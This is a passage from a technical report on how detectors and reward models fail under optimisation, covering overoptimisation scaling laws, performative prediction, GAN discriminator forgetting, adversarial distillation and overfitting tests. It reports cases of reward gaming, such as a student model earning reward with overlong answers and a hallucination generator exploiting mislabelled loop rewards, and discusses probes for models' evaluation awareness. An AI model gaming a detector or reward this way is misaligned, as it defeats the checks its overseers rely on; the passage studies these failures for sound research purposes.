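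Many developers subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the generator from moving further than the reward justifies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the ideal result of such training. Each output's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on that output's reward, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

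In the four-kinds example, this would make a large difference. The frozen detector scores A and B alike, and G0 made them equally often, so ideal training with a KL penalty would keep them equally common. With the right penalty, it would produce the perfect copy of genuine items, which has a KL divergence of 0.83 from G0. G1, which never makes B, gets the same result from the frozen detector but has a divergence of 1.39, so the penalty would rule it out. As the penalty weakened, the generator would approach an even split between A and B, with a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.2 from genuine items.

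That result depends on G0 producing A and B in the right proportion. If G0 had never produced B, the penalty would have kept the trained generator from producing it too. A KL penalty discourages new faults that the detector cannot recognise, but it also preserves the ones G0 already had.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising a chatbot's answers further against a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. A reward model plays the same part in training as a reward detector. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to provide the "gold" score. They then trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised answers against the proxies' scores.

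The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Keeping the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes the damage that builds up later. When the developer keeps the best of n answers, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

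The gold score also fell under best-of-n selection, so overoptimisation can happen without training the generator. This supports the worry about picking the outputs with the highest continuous score. Under the assumptions given earlier, random, regressional error could not produce the fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, but a KL penalty did not. It worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved. This result is less encouraging than the four-kinds calculation. The penalty may have added little because the training algorithm already limited the size of each step. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. KL divergence is also unsuitable for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning moved the generator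 much further than selection did for a similar change in score.

The experiments used models from the long-outdated GPT-3 series, but later work has found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the study is better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

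Aouad and colleagues add an account of how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the proxy's training data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

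Aouad and colleagues tested the theory using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M itself explained 99.0%, a difference too small to tell which fits better. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The tests selected or reweighted up to 8,192 existing answers per prompt, and did not involve training a generator or using human judges. The theory also covers comparisons rather than labelled items. Still, it gives reason to expect that a detector trained on few examples will support only a little optimisation, and that collecting somewhat more data will allow only slightly more.

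### Detectors that change what they detect

One remedy is to refit the detector on the generator's latest outputs and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, neither of which they had tested. Refitting also leaves the regressional error in place.

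Refitting the detector may never end, because each new detector can lead to a new generator. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. In one example, a bank predicts which customers will default on loans, while applicants adjust their finances to look creditworthy. In the version closest to detection, people change their features but the label stays the same, just as a generated text remains generated however it is worded.

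The theory distinguishes two goals, a stable detector and an optimal detector, which may not be the same. A stable detector has the lowest error of any detector on the outputs the generator produces in response to it, so refitting it on those outputs leaves it unchanged. An optimal detector has the lowest error when each detector is tested on the outputs the generator produces in response to that detector.

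Suppose the developers of a generator can keep its old style or switch to a new one. The new style makes the text worse, so they switch only if doing so lowers the balanced accuracy of the detector in use by more than 0.20. A school can choose between two detectors:

| | Balanced accuracy on old style | Balanced accuracy on new style |
|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Detector Y | 0.80 | 0.65 |

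If the school uses X, the developers switch and X's accuracy falls to 0.70. X is still better than Y on the new style, so X is stable. If the school uses Y, switching would gain the developers only 0.15, so they keep the old style and Y's accuracy stays at 0.80. Y is therefore the optimal choice. But X is more accurate on either style, so a school that compared the two detectors on the same texts would always choose X.

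X and Y can differ in this way because the new style has a drawback for developers. If developers cared only about lowering the accuracy of the detector in use, they would switch to the new style in both cases, and X would be the better choice. More generally, a stable detector would then always be optimal. No rival could be more accurate than the stable detector on the outputs developers produce in response to it, and the rival would be no more accurate on outputs aimed at the rival itself. In practice, developers also care about quality and cost, so a stable detector may not be optimal.

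*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The school can check stability by refitting on current outputs and seeing whether it gets X again. To find out that Y is better, it would have to know how the developers would respond to Y.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

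ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model's parameters, and γ measures how sharply the loss, the quantity that training minimises, curves upward around its lowest point. β, which is unrelated to the β in the overoptimisation curves, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

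Without these conditions, retraining may cycle indefinitely. Suppose a generator has two styles and always uses the one the current detector does not flag. If each new detector is trained only on the latest outputs, it will flag the style in current use, and the generator will switch back to the other.

Neural network detectors do not meet the theorem's conditions because the theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which has only one lowest point. Swapping two internal units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the detector's outputs, so the loss generally has several equally low points.

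A slight change in the detector may open a new blind spot, and the next neural generator may shift most of its outputs there, so there is no general reason to expect ε to be small. The theory also assumes that reusing a detector always produces the same data. If developers train G2 from G1, however, G2's outputs also depend on earlier detectors. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a variant of the theory for environments with this kind of memory.

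Retraining may still converge when the conditions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters. Swapping the model's internal units then does not affect the data, but the reformulation does not by itself limit how abruptly a generator can respond.

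Keeping old data may help. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. It also converged faster in their experiments. In the two-style example, a detector refit on both styles might learn to flag both and end the cycle.

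## Training the generator and the detector together

When a developer refits a detector only between generations of a generator, each generation trains against the same detector for long enough to exploit it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a fixed detector for only one small step at a time, because training alternates between updating the generator and updating its detector, the discriminator.

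### One round of training

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, give the usual objective. The discriminator assigns each item x a value D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is genuine. The generator turns random noise z into an output G(z). Training then pulls one quantity in opposite directions:

V = (average of log D(x) over genuine items) + (average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated items)

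Changes to the discriminator raise V, and changes to the generator lower it. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator turns fresh noise into a batch of outputs.
2. The training program adds a batch of genuine items. It knows which items the generator made, so the labels cost nothing.
3. The program adjusts the discriminator slightly to raise V. Genuine items now tend to get higher values of D, and generated items lower ones.
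4. The program holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator slightly, so that its outputs get higher values of D.
5. The next round starts with the changed generator.

In step 4, many GANs train the generator to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D), because with the original goal the generator would learn least from its worst outputs. If the discriminator easily recognises an output and gives it a D of 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) is only 0.01 in terms of the discriminator's raw score, the number that it converts into a probability. The slope of log D at the same point is 0.99.

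During step 4 the discriminator is a frozen detector, so the generator can start to exploit its errors. But the generator changes only a little before the discriminator is updated again.

### What an accuracy of 50% can mean

A discriminator's accuracy during training depends on the discriminator and the generator, which both keep changing. It measures how well the discriminator performs against the generator at that moment, not its general ability to detect generated content.

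Suppose that genuine items come in three equally common kinds, A, B and C. In each of these situations the discriminator has a balanced accuracy of 0.5:

| Situation | Generator makes | Discriminator flags | Balanced accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect generator | A, B and C equally often | only A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak discriminator | only A | half of all items, at random | 0.50 | 0.83 |
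| Moment in a cycle | one third A, two thirds B | only A | 0.50 | 0.67 |

At the start of the cycle, the generator makes only A, and the discriminator learns to flag A, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.83. As the generator switches to B, the accuracy falls to 0.5 and then to 0.33 once the generator makes only B. It returns to 0.83 when the discriminator learns to flag B. The generator's output is never a good copy of the genuine items during this cycle.

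Such swings also occur in current systems. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the student, to imitate the answers of a larger one, the teacher. Before each of 748 updates, they checked how well the discriminator told the teacher's answers from the student's latest ones. Its accuracy averaged 89.4% but fell below 50% six times, once to 41.4%. Ma and colleagues caution that these figures apply to the student and discriminator as a pair.

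To measure how well a discriminator detects generated outputs, a tester has to save a copy of it and run it on a fixed set of outputs. Two discriminators are comparable only if they are tested on the same outputs, so some researchers run tournaments between saved generators and saved discriminators.

### When the generator matches the data

If generated and genuine items follow the same distribution, the optimal detector gives every item a probability of one half. V is then 2 × log(1/2), or about −1.39, the lowest value any generator can reach against an optimal detector. In the earlier example with four kinds of output, V is about −1.00 for G0 and would fall to −1.39 for the perfect copy.

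Once the generator's outputs match the genuine data in distribution, any given item is as likely to be generated as genuine, and no feature helps the discriminator tell which. Further training can only fit chance differences between batches, and it may erase what the discriminator learned from earlier, cruder versions of the generator. A developer who saves the discriminator at the end of a successful run may therefore have a poor detector, even for outputs from the start of that run.

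Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for discriminators that compare pairs of answers. For a given prompt, the ideal score of an answer is

log(teacher's probability of the answer / student's probability of the answer) + a constant

Once the student matches the teacher, the ratio is 1 for every answer, so all answers should get the same score. Any differences in a real discriminator's scores are then errors. The reinforcement learning method in this study, GRPO, divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which can magnify small errors enough to noticeably change the student.

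### How discriminators forget

A neural network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) argue that this happens inside a single GAN, because each new version of the generator is a new task for the discriminator. They identify two causes: the discriminator trains only on the latest outputs, and what separates those from genuine items may not separate earlier outputs.

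Thanh-Tung and Tran's simplest example has one genuine item, at position 0 on a line, and one generated item, for example at +1. The discriminator can separate the two by giving lower scores to items further to the right. But this rule also gives a high score to everything on the left, including an item at −1 that the generator made earlier. The generator moves left and overshoots 0, and the discriminator reverses its rule. This cycle repeats, so the generator keeps oscillating around 0. When Thanh-Tung and Tran kept one old generated item in the training data, the discriminator learned to give its highest score to position 0, and the generator settled close to it.

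A larger experiment used genuine points in eight clusters around a circle. The generator put nearly all its points in one small region, a failure known as mode collapse, and then kept moving from region to region. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the points that the generator had made at step 3,000 as genuine. On images of handwritten digits, the score of a single image generated earlier in training varied almost at random as training continued. The score stayed below one half when the training also penalised steep changes in the score between generated and genuine images.

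These networks are small by today's standards, and some forgot less than others. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, forgot less on photographs of faces than simpler networks did on digits. Still, because of this mechanism, a discriminator that does well on the latest outputs may not recognise older ones, which people may keep circulating for years.

### Replaying old outputs and old opponents

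One remedy is to keep old outputs in the discriminator's training data. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, trained a network to make computer-drawn pictures of eyes look like photographs. Half of the artificial pictures in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from a buffer of its earlier pictures. After each round, new pictures replaced a random selection of those in the buffer. They reasoned that the discriminator should be able to flag any picture the network had ever made, because all of them are artificial.

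A buffer of earlier outputs takes up part of each batch, so the discriminator trains on fewer current outputs. Thanh-Tung and Tran also note that the number of stored items needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, which makes complete coverage impossible for images. Liang and colleagues instead store information about the discriminator. Their method estimates how much each parameter mattered for recognising earlier outputs and penalises changes to the important ones. The penalty gives less weight to older versions, since otherwise it could make the discriminator keep the poor classifications it made at the start.

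Ma and colleagues applied the buffer to language models. Their buffer holds 4,096 comparisons between a teacher's answer and a student's answer, about the last 16 steps' worth, and supplies half of each discriminator batch. With the buffer, discriminator accuracy dipped below 50% once instead of six times. Three other language models used as judges also rated the resulting students higher, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average. However, the accuracy figures come from one run, and each student produced its own answers, so the steadier accuracy may partly reflect a steadier student.

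Replay also changes what the discriminator rewards. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student has just learned to do the same. If half of the student answers in the batch come from earlier students, which gave each answer half the time, then A makes up only 65% of the student answers. The ideal score is then log(0.80/0.65) for A and log(0.20/0.35) for B, a gap of about 0.77 in favour of A. These scores would push a student that already matches the teacher to give A too often until the old answers had left the pool. Ma and colleagues accept some of this bias in return for less erratic rewards.

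A developer can also reuse old opponents rather than old outputs. In *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2017) treat GAN training as a search for a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over several moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who only answers the opponent's last move can end up repeating the same cycle of moves, while one who mixes the three moves equally cannot lose on average. In the example with A, B and C, the generator's equal mix is also the perfect copy. Their method, Chekhov GAN, builds up a sequence of elements during training and combines them into the final generator. They prove that it converges for a restricted class of GANs. For commonly used deep networks, they offer an approximation that was more stable than standard training in their tests.

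### Does an adapting detector escape Goodhart's law?

People usually state Goodhart's law for a fixed measure, so some conclude that it does not apply to a detector that keeps learning.

There is a good argument for training the two together. If the generator moves into a blind spot, its outputs there soon become more common than genuine items of the same kind. Because these outputs are correctly labelled as generated, an ideal discriminator trained on them will flag them, which closes the blind spot. In the four-kinds example, a discriminator that kept learning would flag A, and training would push the generator back towards B, which G1 never made. The same reasoning applies to every blind spot, so the generator can stop changing only when it produces everything in the same proportions as the genuine source. This is the end point the developers wanted, and it stays the same as the discriminator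 changes.

Even if every step of this argument holds, it shows only that the generator's outputs improve. The discriminator ends at chance accuracy, so it can't tell those outputs from genuine ones. The result also depends on the genuine data, so a student model that perfectly imitates a chatbot will imitate its mistakes too.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

The best test of the claim in language models comes from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a student model on a teacher model's text, without access to the teacher's internal probabilities. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues later built on GAD.

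The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra part that produces a score. For each prompt it reads one answer from the teacher and one from the student, and training minimises

−log σ(teacher's score − student's score)

where σ converts the difference into a probability. A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to 88% confidence that the higher-scoring answer is the teacher's. The student then receives its own score as a reward. Before this game begins, the student spends one pass through the data copying the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.

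Chi and colleagues compared this with using a fixed discriminator. They first trained a student to copy the teacher's answers, then froze it and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used its scores as the reward for training the student further. After about 300 steps, the student earned reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the teacher's. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

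This supports the claim for one conspicuous blind spot. A discriminator that keeps seeing overlong answers labeled "student" can learn that long answers tend to come from the student. The paper reports no detection accuracy for either discriminator, though, so subtler blind spots may have remained. Length also remained a clue, since every GAD student wrote longer answers on average than the teacher on all four test sets. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, against 329 for GPT-5-Chat, even though Chi and colleagues had excluded versions with unacceptably long answers when choosing which one to report.

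The students improved. GPT-4o scored the largest student's answers at 50.0 before training and 52.1 after GAD training, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. When trained only to copy the teacher's answers, the same student scored 50.6. In most of the human comparisons, GAD's answers won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

A student can earn good ratings while remaining easy to distinguish from its teacher. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, GAD students received average scores between 41.6 and 48.7 from the three judges, where 50 means as good as the reference answer. But the discriminator in the run they examined still picked out the teacher's answer about nine times in ten, which is far from the end point in the argument, where student and teacher are indistinguishable.

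### Capacity and keeping up

A discriminator can close a blind spot only if it can tell the generated outputs there from genuine items. Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN on small photographs of objects and found that its discriminator could not reliably separate genuine photographs from noisy versions of them. Training did not converge, which they attribute to the discriminator being too weak for the data. A larger discriminator might do better, but it could also memorise the genuine items in its training set.

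Chi and colleagues found that a discriminator larger than the student did not help. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with one of 7 billion. They conclude that the two should be well matched. If the discriminator recognises everything the student can currently produce, its scores may be of little use for telling which answers are slightly better.

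The discriminator also has to keep up with the generator. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 when Chi and colleagues prepared the discriminator and 49.0 when they skipped that step, slightly below the 49.2 from copying alone. The longer the gap between updates, the more the discriminator behaves like a frozen detector. The same concern applies to probes that developers update while they train a language model.

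### When the labels stop being true

The argument also depends on correct labels for every new batch. The label "machine-written" can be applied automatically, but someone has to check each text before labeling it "false".

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, ran into this problem. Their detector looks for statements that contradict a given document or that the document does not support. Human-labelled examples of such hallucinations are scarce, so they trained a generator to produce difficult ones. Both models start from the same base model, and each round has two stages:

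1. The detector stays frozen while the generator trains on its verdicts. The detector judges each answer ten times, with some randomness. The reward is 1 minus the share of correct verdicts, or zero if no verdict is correct, so the generator earns most for hallucinations that are hard but not impossible to catch.
2. The generator stays frozen and writes new answers, which all receive the label "hallucinated". The base model supplies answers that should be faithful to the document. The detector trains on both kinds and earns a reward for each correct verdict.

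The generator learned to earn the reward more easily by giving faithful answers. The detector usually passed these answers, correctly, but the loop counted each pass as a missed hallucination. A faithful answer that the detector wrongly flagged once in ten tries would earn 0.9, the highest reward the formula allows. In the second stage, the detector would then train on faithful answers labeled "hallucinated".

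This shows that a generator's score can improve in three ways:

| What happens to the output | Correct label | Label in the loop | Detector's verdict | What the loop records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes genuine and the label follows | genuine | genuine | genuine | a correct verdict |
| It enters a blind spot | unwanted | unwanted | genuine | a real miss |
| It becomes genuine but keeps its old label | genuine | unwanted | genuine | a miss that never happened |

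Developers usually hope to find a blind spot, which in Hallucination Self-Play gives the detector something to learn. An incorrect label instead makes a good detector look bad, and training on that label then makes the detector worse.

Suppose the loop labels 100 answers as hallucinated and the detector flags 40 of them, for a recorded true positive rate of 40%. Human reviewers then find that all 40 flagged answers are hallucinated but 45 of the other 60 are faithful. The detector's actual true positive rate is 40 out of 55, or 73%. Training it on the loop's labels would teach it to flag the 45 faithful answers too, and its false positive rate would probably rise.

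This third problem cannot arise if the label records only that a machine made the output, so it does not affect the image buffer. A buffer of statements labelled false would preserve any mistakes in those labels.

### Checking the labels

Yang and colleagues added two checks, and the generator's text must pass at least one to earn a reward. The questions come from a data set with known answers, so the first check searches the text for the correct answer and other names for it. If none of them appears, the text passes as a contradiction. The second check extracts names and similar details from the text, which passes as unsupported if any of them appears in neither the question nor the documents.

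The generator then learned to refuse or to give vague replies. Both pass the first check because they leave out the correct answer, although they contain no hallucination. Yang and colleagues therefore gave refusals and evasions a reward of −1.

They tested the safeguards on 500 examples and judged ten answers by hand for each version of the system. Without the two checks, none of the ten answers was hallucinated, although all 500 had earned a reward. With all the safeguards, nine of ten were hallucinated and 91 of the 500 earned a reward. With only the penalty for evasion removed, seven of ten were hallucinated. Samples of ten are enough to show that the two checks matter, but nine and seven are too close to show that the penalty does. The paper also reports an average reward of 1.000 without the checks, which is puzzling because its formula allows at most 0.9.

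The generator also trains against the checks, which are simple detectors themselves. Both checks could miss an answer that contains the correct name but reverses cause and effect, since it neither omits the answer nor adds a new name. The generator would receive no reward for that answer, so it would have little incentive to produce such errors, and the detector would have few examples to learn from.

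### Did the detector improve?

Yang and colleagues tested their detectors on answers with human labels, mainly from the RAGTruth dataset. They report F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. One round of self-play raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter detector from 78.9 to 80.5. A version that writes out its reasoning reached 70.1 with reinforcement learning on human labels alone, and 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 after successive rounds of self-play. GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, scored 74.5 when it also wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning detector's true positive rate rose from 63.1% to 72.4%, while its precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%.

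These figures are better evidence of detection ability than accuracy inside the training loop would be, because the test answers stay the same from round to round. But the test answers include none from the trained generator, so the figures don't measure how often the detector catches the generator it was trained against.

Another experiment used a 4-billion-parameter detector and a broader set of benchmarks to compare training against the evolving generator with training against one that never changed. The detector's F1, averaged over faithful and hallucinated answers, started at 82.5. With the evolving generator, it rose to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after the second. With the unchanged generator and the same total amount of training, it rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, below its score before self-play. Updating the generator therefore helped the detector too, at least over two rounds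 with one model.

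## How detectors overfit and how overfitting is exposed

More training does not always improve a detector. Yang and colleagues trained a hallucination detector against a fixed generator, and the detector got worse, possibly because it overfitted, improving on its training examples but not on other answers.

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 student essays and 1,000 essays by one chatbot. The detector could go wrong in three ways:

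- **Memorising.** It recognises the 1,000 student essays and passes them, but wrongly flags many essays by other students.
- **Learning the marks of one generator.** It looks for phrases that this chatbot overuses. It handles new essays by students and by the same chatbot well, but misses those by other chatbots.
- **Relying on a shortcut.** The student essays came from scanned pages and contain broken lines, so the detector flags any text without them. It catches other chatbots too, but also flags students who type their essays.

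Holding back some of the essays for a test would expose only the memorising, because the held-back chatbot essays contain the same stock phrases as the training essays, and the held-back student essays have the same broken lines. Each of the other faults needs its own test.

### Memorising the training items

A tester can check whether a detector has memorised genuine items by comparing its scores on those it was trained on with its scores on unseen ones from the same source. A detector that generalises should score both sets about equally. In a GAN, the discriminator is more likely to memorise genuine items than generated ones, because the genuine items repeat during training while the generator makes new outputs for every batch.

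Karras and colleagues (2020) used two indicators of this kind for StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator. The first compares average scores on three sets of images, where a higher score means "more likely genuine":

r_v = (training − validation) / (training − generated)

Validation images are genuine images kept out of training. The first indicator, r_v, is 0 if they score like the training images and 1 if they score like generated images. At 1, the discriminator recognises only the genuine images it was trained on. The second indicator, r_t, is the average sign of the scores on training images, counting +1 for positive and −1 for negative. If 900 of 1,000 training images score above zero and the other 100 score below, r_t is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8.

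These invented scores show what r_v measures:

| Discriminator | Training | Validation | Generated | r_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned a real difference | 2.0 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.03 |
| Has partly memorised | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Has only memorised | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |

The training scores are the same in every row, so r_t is the same too. It needs no validation images, but a high value could mean either that the discriminator has memorised the training images or that the generator is still poor and its images are easy to recognise. r_v separates the two cases, but it becomes unstable when training and generated images score almost the same, because its denominator is then close to zero.

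Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, found what looks like memorising in a critic, a detector whose scores have no fixed range. Training pushes the critic's average score for genuine items as far as possible above its average for generated items, with a limit on how steeply the scores may change. The difference between the two averages estimates how far apart genuine and generated items are. This difference was slightly larger for the celebrity photographs used to train the critic than for a test set not used in training. Mild memorising would produce such a gap, but the two sets may also have differed by chance.

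A critic that memorises its training images can still rank generators correctly. Gulrajani and colleagues evaluated 64 GANs twice, once with critics trained on 10,000 genuine images and once with critics trained on 1.29 million. Small sets give biased values because a large critic can memorise them, but results from the two evaluations were strongly correlated. A small set may therefore be enough to tell which of two generators is better, but measuring how well a detector works requires unseen items.

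Memorising generated items can help a critic detect a generator that repeats itself. Gulrajani and colleagues calculated how many genuine images a generator would have to store and replay to score better than a well-trained GAN. It needed 1,024 images on FID, the image-quality measure that can favour memorisation. It needed 32,768 when scored by a small critic, and more than a million when scored by a critic with four times as many channels in each layer.

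### Learning the marks of one generator

The most direct test for overfitting is to run the detector on output from a generator that was absent from its training. Ozaman's test on passages from KazLLM did this and exposed overfitting in a detector that had seemed nearly perfect. The result depends on which generator is chosen, since a generator closely related to the original may produce the same patterns.

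Since a GAN's discriminator and generator have adapted to each other, a tester can judge the generator's outputs with an independent critic instead. Danihelka and colleagues describe it as a critic used only for evaluation, which never influences the generator. The procedure resembles the two-sample test, but compares average scores instead of counting correct verdicts:

1. Developers train the generator on the training images.
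2. The tester trains the independent critic to separate validation images from generated ones.
3. The tester applies the same critic to training images and to a third set of genuine images, the test set.
4. For each of the three sets, the tester subtracts the average score of generated images from the average score of the genuine ones.

If the generator has copied features of its training images, the critic will give those images lower scores than the test images because they more closely resemble generated ones. Suppose the critic's average scores are 1.0 for generated images, 3.0 for validation images, 2.9 for test images and 2.2 for training images. Subtracting the generated images' score gives estimated distances of 2.0 for validation, 1.9 for test and 1.2 for training images. The gap of 0.1 between validation and test images suggests slight memorising by the critic, and the gap of 0.7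 between test and training images suggests that the generator has overfitted.

Danihelka and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The estimated distance to the training images was much smaller than the distance to the test images, both for generators trained against a critic and for those trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the training images as probable as possible. Some generators also got worse on the validation images as training went on, and the researchers warn that looking at the pictures can be misleading in such cases.

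An independent critic can miss the same flaws as the critic used in training, especially if both have the same design. The generators in this study allowed a further check because, unusually, one could calculate the exact probability density they gave any image. Those trained against a critic gave genuine photographs a lower density than a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely does. Their samples looked more coherent than those of the generators trained by maximum likelihood, but their distribution was badly wrong. The problem involved pixels that were too closely correlated, and Danihelka and colleagues suggest that detecting it may take a more powerful critic.

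Im and colleagues used two critics where Danihelka and colleagues had used one. For each of six GANs, they trained one critic to separate generated images from 10,000 of the GAN's training images, and the other to separate them from 10,000 validation images. They then scored both critics on the same 10,000 test images. If a GAN had copied its training images, the first critic would have had little to learn and would have measured a smaller distance than the second.

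On pictures of clothing, the two critics gave nearly the same distances. For a GAN called DCGAN, for example, the distances were 0.408 and 0.412, and Im and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting. On handwritten digits, the distances for the same GAN were 0.300 with the critic trained on training images and 0.259 with the one trained on validation images. Copying would cause a gap in the opposite direction, so this gap is not good evidence of copying. A difference between the two sets of 10,000 digits may explain it.

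### A dispute about the independent critic

Danihelka and colleagues wrote that they were "misusing" their critic when they applied it to training and test images, because it had learned only from validation images. Gulrajani and colleagues make this their main criticism. Because the critic was fitted to only one of the three sets, the three distances are not estimates of the same kind, and it is hard to say how biased each one is.

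Their alternative is to train a new critic from scratch for each set of genuine images, keeping the sets the same size. They tested it on a GAN with 18 million parameters that had learned from 50,000 images. After every 2,000 training steps, they measured the distance between the GAN's output and 10,000 training images, and did the same for two separate sets of 10,000 unseen images, training 300 critics in all. All three distances fell throughout training, but the distance to the training images was substantially smaller than the other two. Because each critic was trained from scratch, this gap could not be left over from earlier critic training.

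The criticism is right that the critic's own memorising can inflate the validation distance. It applies less to the comparison between training and test images, because the critic had seen neither set. That comparison also doesn't depend on the generated images, only on the difference between the critic's average scores on two sets of genuine images. Both methods found overfitting. A single critic takes far less computation than 300, but only the newly trained critics give distances that a tester can compare across all three sets.

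A critic might also favour generators that were trained against a critic. Im and colleagues looked for this bias by scoring three kinds of GAN with the criteria used to train them. On digits, a GAN trained with a least-squares criterion did best even on the Wasserstein criterion. Its distance was 4.50, compared with 7.71 for the GAN trained to minimise that distance. However, they compared only GANs. Gulrajani and colleagues included other kinds of generator, and the GAN got the lowest, and therefore best, score of 12.97, compared with 16.17 and 18.11 for the two others. They concede that the GAN may have won because its training objective was so similar to the test.

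### Shortcuts and matched controls

A test on new items does not expose a shortcut if the new items come from the same sources as the old ones. Testers can expose it with matched controls, which are items that differ in the property the detector is meant to detect but match on the suspected shortcut, or that match on the property but differ in the shortcut.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this method to probes for evaluation awareness. These probes are meant to detect whether a language model represents a prompt as part of a test or as a request from an ordinary user. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and real chat messages. But benchmark questions have a recognisable layout, often with lettered answers, so a probe might learn to detect the layout instead.

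Devbunova crossed the two properties. Besides benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, the data included chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions and, as a stand-in for tests in casual form, opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. Since the benchmark questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, Devbunova picked chat messages whose lengths matched. The table gives the share of prompts that two probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified as evaluation:

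| Prompts | Correct answer | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompts | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but only 0.51 over all four kinds, weighted equally. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formality.

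The controls needed checking too, because the rewriting model had added answers to some of the messages, which hid part of the probe's reliance on the shortcut. With those answers included, the ordinary probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94% or 95%.

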